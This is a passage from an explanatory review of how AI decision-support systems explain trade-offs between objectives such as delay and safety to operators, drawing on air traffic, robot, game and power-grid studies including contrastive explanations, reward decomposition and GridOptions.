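Here *J* is a plan's expected total on an objective, *k* is the weight of that objective, and *δ* is the improvement required. Objective *i* also keeps a very small weight, so that ties go to the plan that improves it most. Sukkerd and colleagues allow only plans that fix one action for each situation, so a coin toss between B and C could never appear as an alternative. They exclude random choices because these are harder to describe and less suited to decisions that people carry out only once.

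Finally, the software fills in a template with the gain, the alternative, the loss and the judgement that the gain is not worth the loss. Slightly reworded for controllers, the template gives these two explanations of B:

- "Resolution A would cut the delay by 40 seconds. However, it would raise the risk of losing separation from 3 to 20 in 10,000. The system rejected A because the time saved is not worth the added risk."
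- "Resolution C would cut the risk of losing separation from 3 to 1 in 10,000. However, it would add 90 seconds of delay. The system rejected C because the reduction in risk is not worth the added delay."

From these, a controller could work out only a wide range for the system's weight, because "not worth" expresses a value judgement without quantifying it. A designer could fix this by adding that, at the current weight, C's lower risk is worth only 20 seconds. A controller who thinks it is worth two minutes would then know exactly what they disagree with.

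### How much improvement to require

The choice of *δ* determines which alternative the operator sees. Sukkerd and colleagues point out that a very small *δ* can produce an alternative so similar to the recommendation that the comparison teaches the user little. In the two-aircraft example, the search for something safer than B gives these results:

| Required reduction in risk | Alternative found | Added delay | Added delay per loss of separation avoided |
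| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1 in 10,000 | D | 60 s | 600,000 s |
| Above 1 and up to 2 in 10,000 | C | 90 s | 450,000 s |
| Above 2 in 10,000 | None | – | – |

The search can find D because it uses a limit on risk, but D makes extra safety seem to require a greater loss of efficiency than it does. For a controller whose own weight is 500,000, B scores 210, D scores 220 and C scores 200, so C is the best resolution. If the system shows only A and D, the controller will correctly judge both to be worse than B but wrongly conclude that B is the best available, even though every figure in the explanation is accurate.

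If *δ* is too large, the search finds no alternative, and the software might report that B's risk is already as low as possible. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest treating the required improvement as a target. The search can then return an alternative that misses the target, with a penalty that grows with the shortfall, as long as the alternative still improves on the recommendation.

The size of the penalty also has to be chosen carefully. If the target is zero risk and the penalty is proportional to the shortfall, the search will return C only when the penalty is above 450,000 seconds per loss of separation. Below that, B itself has the lowest total, even with the penalty added. Sukkerd and colleagues leave the choice of target and penalty to designers in each field.

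### The delivery robot experiment

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether contrastive explanations help people notice when a system's priorities differ from their own. They recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded seven who failed basic checks, such as adding up the cost of a plan.

Each of the remaining 99 participants received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time, and had to treat it as their own priorities. They then judged whether each of three routes proposed by a delivery robot was the best available at those prices. Half of the routes in the study were the best available, and the robot had planned the other half with different priorities. A control group of 49 saw each route on a map, with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw one to three alternatives with contrastive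 explanations.

The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with explanations (95% interval 2.03 to 7.12). Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so this doesn't mean that people were right 3.8 times as often, although the paper puts it that way in its discussion. The published coefficients imply roughly these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

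| Robot's priorities | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Differ from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

People found mismatched priorities harder to spot than matching ones, with odds of a correct answer 0.36 times as high (0.19 to 0.70). Without explanations, their accuracy on mismatches was slightly below chance, but they were about as confident as when the priorities matched. With explanations, they still missed about a quarter of the mismatches.

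Explanations also raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A combined score, which rewarded confidence in right answers and penalised it in wrong ones, rose by 1.72 on a scale from −4 to +4, which eases the concern that explanations made people surer of wrong answers.

The control group saw no alternatives and had to imagine other routes from the map. The benefit may therefore come from the alternatives and their figures, and a plain table might have worked as well as the sentences. The task also suited the method unusually well, because participants had exact prices and could use a calculator to check whether each alternative beat the robot's route. Controllers have no exact prices for delay and risk, and would have to apply their own priorities within seconds. The participants were online workers with assigned priorities, no time pressure and no responsibility for the outcome.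 The experiment is good evidence that these explanations contain what a person needs to detect a mismatch, but much weaker evidence that a busy professional would detect it.

### Systems that learn by trial and error

The robot's planner knows the probability of each outcome in advance. In reinforcement learning, software instead learns what to do by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Sukkerd and colleagues published an early version of their method in 2018. *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation* (Zhan and Cao, 2019) used the same sentence template for a simulated four-legged robot with four objectives, including moving forward and staying upright.

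Their algorithm raises the requirement on one objective in steps and looks for the best alternative at each step, up to a set number. In the two-aircraft example, steps of 1 in 10,000 would produce D and then C, so the controller with a weight of 500,000 would find the better resolution.

The resulting sentences are much less useful. One reads that an alternative would "decrease the Rcont by -1.953", where Rcont is a reward related to contact forces. No operator could weigh that figure against other considerations, which shows how important it is to choose understandable terms at the start. Zhan and Cao did not test the sentences on users.

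Researchers are still working on explanations for learned trade-offs. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) note that most methods for explaining reinforcement learning assume a single reward. Their paper, *TREX*, groups stretches of a system's behaviour into clusters, trains new versions of the system without a given cluster, and measures how the result on each objective changes. In air traffic, this method might show that turning aircraft early accounts for most of the delay. That would help an engineer understand the system's general behaviour, but it wouldn't tell a controller why B is better than C. So far Rajapakse and colleagues have demonstrated the method on simulated robots.

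### When the operator has another alternative in mind

Suppose the system recommends B and compares it with A and C, but the controller was about to send one of the aircraft to a higher altitude. Neither explanation mentions a climb. There are several possible reasons:

- The climb would take 70 seconds and carry a risk of 4 in 10,000. B is better on both, so the climb isn't Pareto-optimal and the search ignores it.
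- The climb would take 75 seconds and carry a risk of 2.5 in 10,000. It is Pareto-optimal, but the search required a larger reduction in risk and went straight to C.
- The software considers only turns and speed changes, so it never evaluated a climb.

The controller can't tell which of these is true. If it is the first, the sentence "A climb would be both slower and riskier" would settle the matter. But the controller will never see that sentence, because of the rule that alternatives must be Pareto-optimal. The rule suits someone who wants to know what trade-offs are available, but not someone who wants to know what is wrong with their own plan.

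Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, found signs of this problem in an experiment with 104 people. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs that choose actions using explicit goals and beliefs. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Some received full explanations, some shorter contrastive ones, and some none.

People trusted the systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. When Winikoff showed participants both kinds side by side, they preferred the contrastive version in two of six scenarios and the full version in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation compared using a spatula to flip a pancake with tossing it in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip.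 Winikoff suggests that people who had never thought of tossing the pancake found this comparison irrelevant, and recommends letting users name the alternative.

Software can also try to guess which answer the person has in mind. Buçinca and colleagues trained a model on ordinary people's choices and used it to predict which wrong answer someone was likely to favour. In their experiment, 628 people chose the best exercise for fictional characters. Participants who saw the AI's advice compared with the predicted answer later got 47% right on their own, against 39% for those whose explanations covered only the AI's choice. Those who saw it compared with a random alternative got 41%, though the difference between this group and the predicted-answer group was only marginally significant.

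Participants followed the AI's wrong recommendations 58% of the time, both when they saw the predicted alternative and when they saw no alternative. In those cases the alternative was even worse than the recommendation, so comparing the two made the wrong advice look good.

### Letting operators ask "why not this?"

Krarup and colleagues let the user choose which alternative to compare with the recommendation. They first showed 15 people plans made by software and collected 168 questions about them. About 90% were contrastive questions about particular decisions, such as why the plan included one action instead of another. Their method turns such a question into a constraint, plans again and shows the new plan beside the original. "Why not a climb?" would become "the resolution must include a climb". The controller would then see the best resolution that includes a climb next to B, even if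 B were better in every way.

Asking about a rejected alternative can also expose a mistake in the original plan. Adding a constraint can't improve a plan that is already the best possible, but planners often have to stop before they find the best one. Krarup and colleagues found that constraints sometimes led to better plans than the original. In one test problem about moving and stacking crates, the constraint from a randomly generated question shortened a plan of about 256 time units by 85. When that happens, it would be false to say the alternative is "not worth it", and the system should change its recommendation.

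Replanning added a median of under 4 seconds to planning time for each test problem, but the planner failed to answer 86 of 840 questions within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. Such waits could be too long for a controller, although a conflict between two aircraft is a much smaller problem than most of those in the tests.

In a second study, 20 volunteers asked the software questions about a warehouse plan. Ten saw the differences between the old and new plans highlighted, along with their costs, and ten saw only the two plans. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. These ratings don't show whether anyone understood the plan better.

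An operator's question can also supply the *δ* that designers find hard to choose, as Sukkerd and colleagues suggest. If a controller asks what it would take to reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000, the search has an exact target and the answer is C, which adds a 90-second delay.

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) let people ask such questions in their own words. A language model translates the question for planning software, which computes the answer, and the language model then puts the answer into ordinary language. The translation was right for 91 of the 100 questions they checked. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

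Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 people who had to plan a family's afternoon with too many activities for the time available. Participants who could ask freely scored an average of 20.8 out of 27, and those who chose from a fixed menu of questions scored 20.5, which is not a significant difference. Participants rated the free version as more helpful. People in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions, so the software suggested some, and 62% of the questions asked in the free version came from these suggestions. This partly brings back the original problem, because the software is again choosing what to compare. Experienced operators would presumably need fewer suggestions, since they often have a plan of their own.

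### A trial with ships' officers

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tested contrastive explanations with four experienced deck officers in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*. The officers watched videos of a system that proposes manoeuvres to avoid collisions at sea, and accepted or declined each proposal. The display compared the proposal with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn the other way. To save reading time, each explanation mentioned only the objective on which the proposal improved most. For B and C, an explanation written this way would mention the 90 seconds saved but not the tripled risk, so the operator would not learn of the trade-off from it.

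The officers rated the explanations useful for understanding the system but were less sure that they contained enough information for a decision. Their answers also suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer largely ignored them in a simple encounter because the planned path was clear from the map, while another thought they could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. With four participants and no comparison group, the study can't establish whether the explanations improved decisions. The officers could also pause and rewind the videos.

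Jose and colleagues picked the type of alternative for each encounter by hand, with advice from a certified officer, but three of the four participants wanted to choose it themselves. One said alternatives that slow the ship were unnecessary because officers rarely reduce speed to avoid a collision.

Three of the four also rejected the proposed manoeuvre in an encounter with two oncoming ships. They wanted to contact the other ships and then take a route that breaks an international collision rule. The software could compare courses and speeds but could not negotiate with another crew, so it could not have evaluated their plan even with a "why not this?" button.

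## Explaining a recommendation by splitting its score into objectives

An explanation such as "C is safer than B, but slower" requires a separate figure for each objective. Planning software can calculate these figures from its model of the situation. Software that learns by trial and error usually gives each action a single score that combines delay and risk. Reward decomposition splits that score into one part per objective.

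### How a learning system scores an action

Researchers call software trained by reinforcement learning an agent, and its rule for choosing actions its policy. Many agents learn a Q-value for each action *a* in each situation *s*. This is the total reward to expect if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy:

> *Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor *γ*, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value.

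Suppose an air traffic agent loses one point per second of delay and 100,000 points for a loss of separation, with no discounting (*γ* = 1). Its Q-value for resolution B is −60 − 100,000 × 0.0003 = −90, which is B's score from the two-aircraft example with the sign reversed.

Every reward this agent receives is a delay part plus a risk part. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so one can collect all the future delay terms in one total and all the risk terms in another:

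> *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(delay) + *Q*(risk)

Both parts must refer to the same future, in which the agent follows the same policy. A display can then show one bar per objective:

| Resolution | Delay bar | Risk bar | Q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −20 | −200 | −220 |
| B | −60 | −30 | −90 |
| C | −150 | −10 | −160 |

Subtracting one action's row from another's explains the choice between them. Compared with A, B loses 40 points on delay and gains 170 on risk. Compared with C, B gains 90 on delay and loses 20 on risk. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) calls these differences a reward difference explanation.

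The bars are easy to misread because they show weighted quantities. B's risk bar is 30 points long because its risk, 3 in 10,000, is multiplied by a weight of 100,000. With a weight of 25,000, the same risk would produce a bar 7.5 points long. A short risk bar can therefore mean that the action is safe or that the system gives safety little weight. Displaying the risk itself alongside the bar removes this ambiguity.

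Designers have to split the reward before training because nobody can recover the parts from the combined reward afterwards. Wang, Yang and colleagues make this point about aircraft conflicts in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (2022). They simulated an aircraft that chooses its own route through other traffic, and trained one network on safety and another on reaching the destination. They report that the split made the agent easier to explain and improved its performance.

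Engineers can also use the parts of a score to check their own software. In the Delft master's thesis *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hermans (2021) trained an agent on conflicts between two aircraft. The agent's score had separate parts for losing separation, issuing an instruction and deviating from the flight path, which helped the designer examine what the agent had learned.

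### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

Two bars are easy to compare, but some agents have more than ten types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which lists only the most important reasons for preferring one action to another. The software finds it in three steps:

1. Add up all the disadvantages of the preferred action.
2. Take its advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that total.
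3. Leave out the smallest advantage chosen in step 2, and find the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the remaining ones. These show why every chosen advantage was necessary.

B scores better than A because its 170-point advantage on risk outweighs its 40-point disadvantage on delay. It scores better than C because its 90-point advantage on delay outweighs its 20-point disadvantage on risk. Each comparison has only one advantage and one disadvantage, so the explanation needs to include both.

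Now suppose the system keeps a separate delay part for each aircraft. B delays only the first aircraft, while C leaves that one alone and delays the second and two others behind it. The totals are the same as before:

| Part of the score | B | C | B's advantage over C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay to aircraft 1 | −60 | 0 | −60 |
| Delay to aircraft 2 | 0 | −55 | +55 |
| Delay to aircraft 3 | 0 | −50 | +50 |
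| Delay to aircraft 4 | 0 | −45 | +45 |
| Risk | −30 | −10 | −20 |
| Total | −90 | −160 | +70 |

B's disadvantages add up to 80. Its largest advantage, 55, does not outweigh them, but its two largest, 55 and 50, together outweigh them at 105. Without the 50, only 55 would remain, and the 60-second delay to aircraft 1 outweighs that by itself. The explanation therefore consists of the time saved for aircraft 2 and 3 and the time lost for aircraft 1.

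The explanation no longer includes risk, so a controller who reads it will not learn that C has a third of B's risk. The controller would have learned this if the designer had kept delay as a single part. The method ranks reasons only by size, so a designer who wants operators to always see the effect on safety has to add a separate rule for it.

These explanations often leave out a lot. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) tested an earlier version of the method that listed only advantages. Their agent collected fruit while avoiding lightning, and had nine types of reward. In one comparison, three fruits worth 0.22 points outweighed four disadvantages worth 0.20. In the vast majority of comparisons, a single advantage was enough to outweigh the disadvantages.

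### Bars that describe a different policy

Some training methods base each part of the score on a different future. The hybrid reward architecture (HRA), for example, trains each part as if the agent would pursue only that objective from the next step on. In air traffic, the delay bar would show the delay if the aircraft later took the fastest route, and the risk bar would show the risk if it later took the safest one. No single flight can do both, so the sum of the bars is generally too optimistic.

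Juozapaitis and colleagues show the effect in a small grid game. An HRA agent stood directly below a treasure, and moving up would have collected it and ended the game. Instead, the agent kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its bars showed expected future reward from both the treasure and some gold, because each part was calculated for a different sequence of later actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part using the action that the whole agent would take next. They proved that this gives the correct parts when the agent stores its values in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the networks they trained for the grid game came very close to the correct values.

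### Experiments with games and simulated driving

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Fourteen times, they predicted which of four targets it would attack and then saw its choice. One group got no explanation, a second saw reward bars for six types of reward, a third saw charts of the inputs that most influenced the agent, and a fourth saw both. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

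People who saw bars, with or without the charts, gave better descriptions than people who did not (p = 0.012). But only the group that saw both the bars and the charts did significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005).

Predictions varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. In three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with no explanation predicted best. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Participants had at least eight minutes per decision, whereas controllers often have about two.

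The bars also overstated the expected losses from attacking friendly forces. They showed large losses, although the trained agent attacked friendly forces only when it had no other target, because they still included random attacks it had made during training. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent seemed too afraid of attacking friendly forces. If an air traffic agent had the same flaw, its risk bars could overstate the risk of every resolution by allowing for random turns that it no longer makes.

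Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether people could identify an agent's priorities. In one study, 127 people judged four simulated cars with different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping right. In another, 159 people judged three agents that played Pacman. Some participants saw video clips, and others saw still images with reward bars. Both formats showed either random moments or a behaviour summary, a set of moments that an algorithm picks as important.

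Bars helped people identify priorities in both studies (p < 0.02 for the cars and p < 0.001 for Pacman). Behaviour summaries helped Pacman participants who had no bars, but added no significant benefit for those who did. Summaries may still help people with bars when priorities are close. For a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people with bars and a summary were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people with bars and random moments, though the confidence intervals overlap widely.

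Every car also lost points for crashing, but the charts had no bar for crashes, so the driving study did not test whether people can see how an agent weighs safety. Septon and colleagues also trained their agents with HRA. Under HRA, a larger reward still tends to produce a longer bar, so people can infer an agent's priorities from the bars even if the bars show outcomes that its policy would never produce. The studies could not detect this mismatch because participants had to identify priorities, not predict outcomes.

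Some of the same researchers then added the outcomes of actions the agent did not take. Their method, COViz, plays the agent's choice and its second choice side by side for the next few steps. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested it on simulated cars, again without a bar for crashes. In the first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw three types each. These are the average shares of correct answers about the cars' priorities:

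| What participants saw | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clips of the chosen actions only | 31% | – |
| Outcomes of both actions | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Outcomes and bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone, while the difference between bars and outcomes was not significant. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first study did not have this problem. Although the combination helped most, 53% of participants in the second study ranked it last in preference, and one called it too confusing.

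The equivalent for a controller would be bars for resolutions B and C next to the predicted aircraft tracks under each. The bars would show how the system scores the two resolutions, and the tracks would show what it predicts will happen. It is unclear whether a controller could use both in time, since these participants were online workers judging simulated cars without a controller's workload.

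### Tracing a trade-off to patterns of behaviour

Reward bars explain one choice at a time. They can show that an agent predicts a 60-second delay, but not which of its recurring behaviors tend to cause delays. TREX, which Rajapakse and colleagues published in March 2026, addresses that question for agents that accept a preference setting, such as equal weight on speed and energy saving.

The method cuts recordings of the agent at a given setting into stretches of 20 time steps and groups similar behaviour into clusters. It then leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how the results change. The baseline is a stand-in for the agent, trained on all the recordings. If speed rises and energy saving falls when a cluster is missing, the behaviour in that cluster probably traded speed for energy saving.

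The clearest results came from a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, with equal weight on both objectives:

| Recordings used for training | Change in speed score | Change in energy-saving score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All except cluster 0 (short, slow hops) | +34% | −15% |
| All except cluster 1 (long, fast strides) | +24% | −6% |
| All except cluster 2 (long, fast strides) | −29% | +11% |

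The first and last rows make sense because a robot that never encounters slow hops becomes faster, and one that misses many of the fast strides becomes slower. The middle row is harder to explain. Rajapakse and colleagues describe clusters 1 and 2 in the same terms, yet removing them had opposite effects, so someone watching the recordings could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about cluster 1.

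With 75% of the weight on speed, removing any one cluster changed each score by less than 5% for both this robot and a swimming one. Perhaps no single habit was essential with this weighting, or the remaining recordings contained enough similar behaviour.

TREX also scores each cluster's influence on the trade-off, based on the difference between its effects on the two objectives. For example, a four-legged robot had to cover distance both east and north, and removing its fast diagonal runs reduced both distances by 13 to 14%. Because the two effects were nearly equal, the diagonal runs scored almost zero. That is reasonable for a measure of trade-offs, but a low score doesn't mean the behaviour is unimportant.

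The explanations describe the stand-in, which can differ from the original agent. At one setting, the swimming robot's stand-in scored 36% higher on speed than the original, a bigger difference than removing any cluster made. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the burden of training a new model for every cluster. They did not test whether the results help people understand an agent.

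### A "safety" bar that measures something else

A bar shows what its part of the reward measures, even if its label suggests something else. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, simulated an aircraft that has to fly around a no-fly zone. They plan to add reward decomposition, and their reward is already a sum of parts. It subtracts 200 points for entering the zone and 50 for touching the edge of the simulated map. If both penalties were grouped under "safety", the bar would partly measure whether the aircraft stays on the map. Even a bar for the no-fly zone alone wouldn't measure how much distance the aircraft keeps from the zone, because passing just outside it is penalized no more than passing ten miles away.

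Splitting the score into fine enough parts can expose a related problem, in which a safety penalty barely affects the agent's decisions. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, with a large penalty for crashing and small "shaping" rewards that guide learning, for example for slowing down and approaching the landing pad. The bars showed that the shaping rewards determined almost every decision, even near the ground, and that the crash penalty had hardly any influence. The agent landed safely, but mostly because of the shaping rewards. If the designers had combined the crash penalty and the reward for slowing down into one "safety" bar, they might never have noticed how little the crash penalty mattered.

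Software can now choose the labels too. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the code of a reward function and asks it to split the function into parts and name them. An engineer can automatically check that the parts add up to the original reward, but the check would still pass if someone exchanged the "delay" and "risk" labels.

Checking the signs of the bars is another simple way to find errors. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive values for rewards that could only be negative, and traced them to an error that grew during training. A better test of a safety bar is to define it as something people can observe, such as the probability of passing within 5 miles, and compare its predictions with the results of many simulated encounters.

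### Objectives that do not add up

Reward decomposition assumes that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its parts. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) states this assumption and gives the example of a flying robot that should land on flat ground and away from crowds. If each condition earns one point, a flat spot in the middle of a crowd scores the same as an uneven spot in an empty field, although most people would consider the crowded spot far worse.

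If the designer instead awards a single point only when both conditions hold, a flat, empty site scores 1 and an uneven, crowded one scores 0, but there is no unique way to divide that point between two bars. Starting from the uneven, crowded site, levelling the ground adds nothing, and then removing the crowd adds the whole point. In the opposite order, levelling the ground adds the whole point.

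Delay and safety can interact in the same way. The 150-second delay in resolution C is inconvenient for an aircraft with plenty of fuel but dangerous for one running low. If the reward counts every second of delay equally, the delay bar will understate the problem for the aircraft low on fuel, and the risk bar will not show it.

In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020), a neural network combines the predictions for the separate parts, so the score need not be their sum. The paper extends minimal sufficient explanations to this case. The software then needs a rule for dividing the credit among the parts, and different rules can produce different bars. It is sometimes simpler to turn one objective into a constraint. For example, the robot could rule out every crowded site and then add up the remaining objectives as before.

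### Averages that hide timing and uncertainty

B's risk bar of −30 is an average that no single encounter produces. The risk score is zero in 9,997 of 10,000 encounters and −100,000 in the other three. A delay bar of −30 could mean a delay of 30 seconds every time. The two bars look identical, but a controller might feel very differently about them.

A chart with one bar per objective does not show when the agent expects a penalty, as *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) points out. The paper proposes splitting the score by future time step instead. Timing matters to a controller, who has more opportunity to correct a risk ten minutes ahead than one a minute ahead.

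Discounting makes the problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a loss of separation 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its full penalty. B's risk bar would shrink from 30 to 11 points, although the probability of losing separation would still be 3 in 10,000.

The estimate may also be wrong. Suppose the agent's figure for B comes from 10,000 simulated encounters with three losses of separation. The 95% confidence interval for the true risk is then roughly 0.6 to 8.8 in 10,000, so the risk bar could be anywhere from 6 to 88 points long. At the upper end, B's total cost would be 148, and D, at 140, would be the better choice. An agent that learns the whole distribution of future rewards instead of the average would show that B's cost comes from a rare disaster, but not whether three losses in 10,000 is the right rate.

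A designer could draw the interval on the bar and mark the point where the recommendation would change. For B, that point is a risk of 8 in 10,000, assuming D's estimate is exact. A controller could then see that the evidence does not quite settle the choice between B and D, although the bars alone would show B as clearly better.

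## Showing operators several options instead of one recommendation

When the evidence doesn't settle whether B or D is better, a system can show the controller both without recommending either. Most of the explanation methods described so far give reasons for a single recommendation, here B, which the controller accepts or rejects. A display of Pareto-optimal options instead lists A, B, C and D with their delays and risks, and the controller picks one.

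A display that recommends one option can contain the same figures as one that lists several without recommending any. With the list, though, the controller decides how much efficiency to give up for a lower risk, so the software doesn't have to weight safety against efficiency.

A list of options can still implicitly recommend one, for instance if option B always appears at the top in green. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) treats any ranking as reflecting the "preferences" of the system that produced it.

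### The case against recommending

Miller (2023) makes the best-known argument for leaving the choice open in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. He proposes evaluative AI, software that helps people narrow down the options and gives evidence for and against each one they want to consider, usually without recommending any. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven, and the doctor can look up which features of the lesion support or count against each.

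Miller argues that people fixate on recommendations. Some accept them when they are wrong, others dismiss them when they are right, and explanations often fail to help because people don't engage with them. He also objects that contrastive explanations compare everything with the recommended option. If the system recommends B, such an explanation doesn't help a controller who is deciding between A and C. They need to know that C takes 130 seconds longer than A and lowers the risk by 19 in 10,000.

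His other argument is that experts usually start with an idea and test it, so a tool that gives an answer first interferes with this. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. The finding supports tools that criticise the operator's own plan, but it is a poor argument for giving operators a long list of options and asking them to stay neutral.

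Trade-offs also differ from diagnoses. More evidence can settle whether a lesion is a melanoma, but not whether C's lower risk is worth another 90 seconds. Miller compares five approaches, including evaluative AI, and concedes that none of them helps determine what the people affected value.

There is little evidence so far that the approach improves decisions. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports an experiment in which it did not improve them, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence for and against. Miller anticipated this risk and recommends evaluative AI for medium- and high-stakes decisions that are infrequent and leave time to explore. Planning tomorrow's power grid fits that description much better than air traffic control does.

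### How many options there are

Grid operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing the layout of a substation, where several lines meet on metal bars called busbars. Opening a coupler, the switch between two busbars, splits the junction and shifts power onto other lines. This is much cheaper than paying power stations to change their output. A day's plan specifies a layout for each hour.

In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) found every Pareto-optimal plan for one congested day on part of the Dutch grid, within set limits on switching. The four objectives were the worst line loading if any one element fails, the number of open couplers, the number of layout changes, and the hours spent away from the normal layout. The 163,807,652 Pareto-optimal plans produced only 83 different combinations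 of results.

An operator could read 83 rows, but each would represent about two million plans on average. Plans in the same row score the same on the four objectives but can differ in ways that matter to an operator, such as which substations they involve. Groeneveld and colleagues also mention that the objectives notably omit the probability of failing to meet demand.

Software that can't check every plan has to search for good ones and may miss the best. Groeneveld and colleagues also tested an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising plans. Its best version found 9 of the 83 combinations. None of its plans removed every overload, although such plans existed, including some that changed the layout only once. An operator who saw only the algorithm's list might have concluded that switching could not solve the problem and paid power stations instead.

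### How GridOptions builds its list

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a tool called GridOptions that shows operators a list of options. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room, and as an application of evaluative AI. Operators use it in the evening, when they check whether any lines are forecast to overload the next day. The first version covers part of the grid with nine controllable substations.

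Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, explain how the software gets from a huge number of layouts to a short table:

1. It calculates the load on each line for every layout and hour, both with the grid intact and with any one element out of service. It considers only layouts with at most three open couplers.
2. It discards layouts that would overload a line in the hour concerned. From the rest, it selects those that remain usable for the longest stretches.
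3. It draws many random sets of weights for five objectives: the load with the grid intact, the load after one failure, the number of times the layout changes, the number of open couplers, and the amount of switching at each change. For each set of weights, it finds the few plans with the lowest total cost, much as a route planner finds the shortest path. It also adds plans that keep one layout all day.
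4. It groups plans that involve the same substations. From each group, it picks the best plan on each objective, the best on average, and several with the fewest layout changes. There are usually four or five groups, which gives about 20 to 30 plans.
5. It recalculates the loads for these plans with a more accurate model and shows the results in a table.

For each plan, the table shows the highest loads, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers, hour by hour. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. The operator can sort and filter the plans, open one to see the load on individual lines, and then choose.

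### What is settled before the operator sees the table

The designers make several trade-offs before the operator chooses. The filter in step 2 treats the load limits as constraints, so it removes a simple layout that would slightly overload one line for an hour, even if an operator might have preferred to use it and ask a power station for a small change in output. The tool doesn't consider such changes, so the table can't show whether a complicated switching plan is worth the money it saves.

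When weights are drawn at random, the results depend on how the designer scales the objectives. Suppose a designer used the same approach for the two aircraft, drawing one weight for delay and one for risk that add up to 1, with every split equally likely. If delay is in seconds and risk is a probability, B ranks above A in about 1 draw in 23,500, so a thousand draws would almost certainly produce a list containing only A, the riskiest resolution. If the designer first divides each quantity by its largest value in the table (150 seconds and 2 in 1,000), A ranks first in 24% of the draws, B in 62% and C in 14%.

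No weight gives D the best score, so it would never win a draw. GridOptions partly avoids this problem by keeping several plans for each set of weights. At a weight of 100,000, for example, D comes second to B, so a list of the two best resolutions would include D.

In a later system, the designers make more of the judgements. El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, trained software to propose a layout for each hour, then searched for the best plan with one layout change, with two, and so on. The system produces a day's plans in 4 to 7 minutes, but covers only two of the five objectives. In one version, the training reward gave a weight of 0.7 to how long a layout stays usable and 0.15 to each of two measures of line loading. The operator can choose how often to switch, but only among layouts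 proposed by software trained with those weights.

An open list is still useful, because an operator who can choose among 25 plans has more say than one who can only accept or reject a single plan. TenneT also involved operators throughout development. But the people who set the filters and scales have made value judgements, and operators need to know about them for the same reasons they need to know a weight.

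### What is known about GridOptions in use

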